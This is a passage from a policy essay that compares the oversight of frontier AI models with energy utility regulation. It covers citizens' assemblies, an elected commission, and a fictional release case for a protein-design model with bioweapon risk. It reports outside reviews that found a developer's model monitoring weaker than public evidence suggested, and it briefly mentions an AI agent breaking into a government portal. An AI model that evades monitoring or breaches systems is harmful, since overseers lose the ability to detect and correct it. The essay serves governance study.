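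The private version of Anthropic's report included examples that the company had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have reached the same overall verdict but trusted the monitoring too much, which would become dangerous once models were more capable. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's report to work from, so they couldn't check for evidence missing from both versions.

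Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public version described the speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement could be true and still mislead readers, much as the Supply System's tight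 budgets misled investors who took them for forecasts.

In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want its confidential information to help rival developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

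Outside review can improve a company's report. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research as inadequately supported and expected the company to revise the public version. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, whereas a utility can't choose which witnesses may question it.

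### What citizens should do and what they shouldn't

Citizens are better suited to some parts of overseeing a frontier model than to others. An assembly can decide how much risk people should accept and for what benefits, because this depends on values and members have time to think. It can also review afterward whether companies and officials followed the rules.

An assembly shouldn't diagnose an incident. When an AI agent breaks into a government portal, specialists need to read its logs quickly, and sharing the details with 100 people could help the next attacker.

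Emergency decisions are harder to assign. Officials may have to act within hours, but shutting down a service that millions of people rely on is a serious use of power. An assembly could set limits on that power in advance, for example by letting officials suspend public access to a model for up to 14 days without a hearing.

The line between reviewing conduct and diagnosing a fault is less clear in practice. Assembly members can judge without expert help whether OpenAI should have taken four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. To judge whether OpenAI should have found the breach sooner, they would need specialists to explain how hard it was to spot among billions of agent runs, and those specialists could influence the verdict by leaving things out.

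An elected board could have the legal power to decide whether a company may release a model, and voters could remove its members. The decision involves applying general limits to a particular model, hearing the company's side and taking responsibility for the result. Neither an assembly nor a panel of testers is well placed to make it.

### A release decision, as an illustration

This case is fictional, and its numbers only illustrate how the steps would work. Suppose a large state has an elected five-member AI commission that must approve a new frontier model before its developer can offer it there. A developer applies to release a model that helps biologists design proteins but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

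Before the developer applies, an assembly of 150 residents sets risk limits. Its members don't estimate the risk of any model. They decide what the commission should do at each level of risk:

| Estimated yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack if everyone can use the model | What the assembly allows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Release to everyone |
| 0.1% to 1% | Release to vetted laboratories only |
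| Above 1% | No release |

Whoever writes the options could steer the members' choice, a problem that Climate Assembly UK also faced. Members should be able to move the lines, add rows, and hear a second briefing from people who disagree with the first. The commission might also weaken the result, as France's government and parliament did with the French climate assembly's proposals. State law could require the commission to apply the limits unless four of its five members vote to depart from them and publish their reasons.

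The developer then files its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a filing might look like. It runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its misalignment section makes numbered claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This format would suit a hearing because opponents could challenge one claim at a time.

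In the fictional case, the developer estimates that the model would create a 2% yearly chance of an attack without safeguards. It adds a filter that it says blocks 98% of dangerous requests. If the risk falls in proportion, the chance is:

2% × 0.02 = 0.04%

That is low enough for release to everyone. But the Supply System's managers hid from the board a cost estimate they disliked, and South Carolina's utility withheld a critical review of its reactors. A developer could likewise file the favorable estimate and withhold a worse one. The commission should require every internal estimate and outside review, including those managers rejected, and a senior executive should swear that the filing is complete.

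Commission staff and outside testers check the filter next. If they use the developer's list of dangerous requests, they will probably confirm its claim that the filter stops 98% of them. Many Northwest utilities similarly relied on demand forecasts that Bonneville had prepared. In this case the testers write their own requests, and the filter stops only 80% of them. The risk is now 2% × 0.20 = 0.4%, so only vetted laboratories could use the model. To keep the testers independent, the commission should choose them and pay them from a fee on all developers.

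At the hearing, a patients' group supports the release and a biosecurity group opposes it. A rival developer also intervenes, perhaps because it would gain from a delay. The biosecurity group's expert asks where the 2% came from. The developer and the commission's staff both took it from one survey of specialists, whose answers ranged from 0.5% to 6%. Applying the testers' result for the filter lowers the 6% to 1.2%, which would still rule out any release.

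Everyone else had argued about the filter and accepted the 2% figure without question. Experts in an energy case can miss a faulty demand forecast in the same way. An intervenor can catch such an error only if it has access to the evidence and enough money to hire an expert before the case ends.

The commissioners must now choose between the middle estimate and the cautious one. More technical training wouldn't settle this, because it is a choice about how careful to be. Nobody asked the assembly about it. The commissioners vote 3–2 to use the middle estimate and approve release to vetted laboratories. It would have been better to ask the assembly about this choice, for example whether to act on a figure with a one in ten chance of being too low. The Supply System's consultants had drawn a similar distinction between a target and a budget for raising money.

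Amendments can also cancel each other out, as the votes on Tucson Electric Power's profit did. Suppose vetting cuts the number of dangerous requests to a quarter. With the filter in place, the risk would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%. But a second commissioner persuades the others to loosen the filter for vetted laboratories, so that it blocks only 20% of dangerous requests instead of 80%:

2% × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.4%

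The risk has returned to its original level, but a voter who heard only about the vetting would think the commission had reduced it. Staff should recalculate the risk of the final package and publish the result before the vote.

Campaign money is a danger at this stage too, because a developer could spend heavily to elect the commissioners who would decide whether it could sell its product. Voters see no monthly bill from an AI release, so they may notice a bad decision only after an accident. The state could require disclosure of political spending before the election and bar the commission from granting major approvals between an election and the new members' first day. Neither rule would stop a company from helping candidates who already agree with it.

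Six months later, a second assembly reviews the result. Suppose a thief used a laboratory's stolen account for two weeks, and the developer waited another month before telling the commission. Specialists explain how it happened, and the assembly decides whether the developer and the commission followed the rules and whether the limits should change.

The law could require the commission to reopen an old decision when two-thirds of the assembly ask for it, so that officials can't ignore the assembly's findings. The assembly could also send voters a one-page summary before the next commission election, like the guides that Oregon's panels write. New members drawn for the second assembly would not be defending limits they had set themselves, but they would need time to learn what the first group already knew.

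No state has tried this combination. Texas came closest in the 1990s, when randomly chosen customers gave their priorities and a utility commission reviewed the resulting plans, but the commissioners were appointed rather than elected. The illustration also assumes that someone can meaningfully estimate the chance of an attack. If the specialists' estimates had ranged from 0.001% to 20%, the assembly's limits would have given the commission very little guidance.

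### Where the comparison with energy fails

A utility can't move its power lines to another state. It also accepts regulation in exchange for a monopoly and a chance to earn a return on its investment. An AI developer has no such bargain with a state. If it dislikes the commission's terms, it can withdraw from that state's market and keep its customers elsewhere. A delay also gives business to the developer's rivals, a risk that a utility with a monopoly doesn't face. A commission would therefore have the most influence if it covered a large market and applied the same rules to every developer of comparable models.

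In the illustration, many of the people at risk would have no vote, because an attack could take place in another state or country. Tenants at the Salt River Project also lack a vote, though the problem there is smaller in scale. The assembly could include people from elsewhere, and other governments could intervene in the hearing. But the commissioners would still answer only to the state's voters, who might accept a risk to strangers in exchange for a benefit to themselves. A global constitution like the one Landemore proposes could at least set out some limits that no local majority should override.

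Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than in a rate case. A power company's contract may be confidential for commercial reasons, whereas publishing detailed results from a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone attack a city. The commission could hold part of the hearing in private, with a security-cleared advocate to question the developer on the public's behalf. Other intervenors and voters would then have to trust the people in that hearing without being able to check their work.

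Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because outside scientists bear the risk of a catastrophe but gain less than company employees do from moving fast. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. The commission rather than the company should decide what stays secret, because the company may want to redact evidence for commercial reasons as well as safety reasons. The commission could publish a list of what it withheld, as METR did, and note which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

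The comparison with energy is weakest for downloadable models. If the developer in the illustration lets people download the model, anyone with a copy can try to remove the filter. Without the filter, the estimated risk returns to 2%, so the assembly's limits would rule out the release. A commission can lower an electricity price next year or halt a half-built plant, but a developer can't recall a model from thousands of private computers. One remedy is to require the company to offer the model through its own servers for a period before publishing the files.

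That remedy fails if another developer has already published an equally capable model. Refusal would then deprive the state's residents of the benefits without making them much safer. A commission could count only the risk that a release adds to the risk from models already available. But then each developer could use the previous release to justify its own, and a series of small increases could add up to a risk that no assembly would have accepted at the start.

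### Can an assembly keep up?

Energy regulators usually have time, because a power plant takes years to build. AI models improve much faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, growth over any period is:

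growth factor = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study period of South Korea's reactor poll | 33 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Longest initial waiting period in Amodei's plan | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Assembly about as long as France's climate convention | 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Regulatory case lasting a year | 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 times |

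The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the same trend continued through a nine-month assembly, that would rise to about 153 hours, or almost four working weeks. An assembly that spent nine months judging one model would probably report after the developer had already replaced it. The trend may speed up or slow down, though, and a model that can do tasks 5.7 times as long isn't necessarily 5.7 times as dangerous.

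Limits set in advance avoid part of this problem, as long as they are based on harm rather than a level of capability. Suppose an assembly spent nine months deciding that models with a time horizon above 50 hours needed special approval. If the time horizon were 27 hours at the start, it would reach 50 in a little over three months, long before the assembly finished. A limit on the chance of a mass-casualty attack would still make sense after the time horizon had doubled several times.

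Someone has to judge when a model has crossed a limit, even a well-chosen one. METR and Anthropic didn't fully agree about the company's early warning threshold, although they had access to much of the same evidence. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons in the same report in which it assessed its models. The changes may have been improvements, but a limit is more convincing when the company it applies to can't revise it alone.

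A standing assembly could update the limits more often. For example, it could have 150 members who each serve for a year, with 50 replaced every four months. Most members would already know the subject when a new problem came up, so they could meet within days. But members who hear from the same few companies all year may come to share those companies' assumptions, as some utility regulators do. Shorter terms reduce that danger but give members less time to learn.

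The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI tools to let tens of thousands of people take part in a deliberation while talking in small groups. That would make an assembly bigger and perhaps more representative, but it wouldn't make the members much better at judging facts if they all read the same misleading briefing.

In *AI governance*, DemocracyNext questions whether slowness is a fault, describing deliberation as perhaps "an intentional way to slow things down just enough" to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account. That works if developers wait. If only one state's developers have to wait, their rivals elsewhere will keep going, and the companies that waited for the assembly will not want to do so again.

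The commission would also still need time for each case after setting limits in advance. Testers have to examine the model, intervenors have to read the results, and commissioners have to hear both. Even with a 90-day deadline, models elsewhere could improve by a factor of about 1.8 during the case. Tucson Electric Power filed its request in 2025 and got a decision in November 2026, from regulators who had overseen that kind of business for decades.
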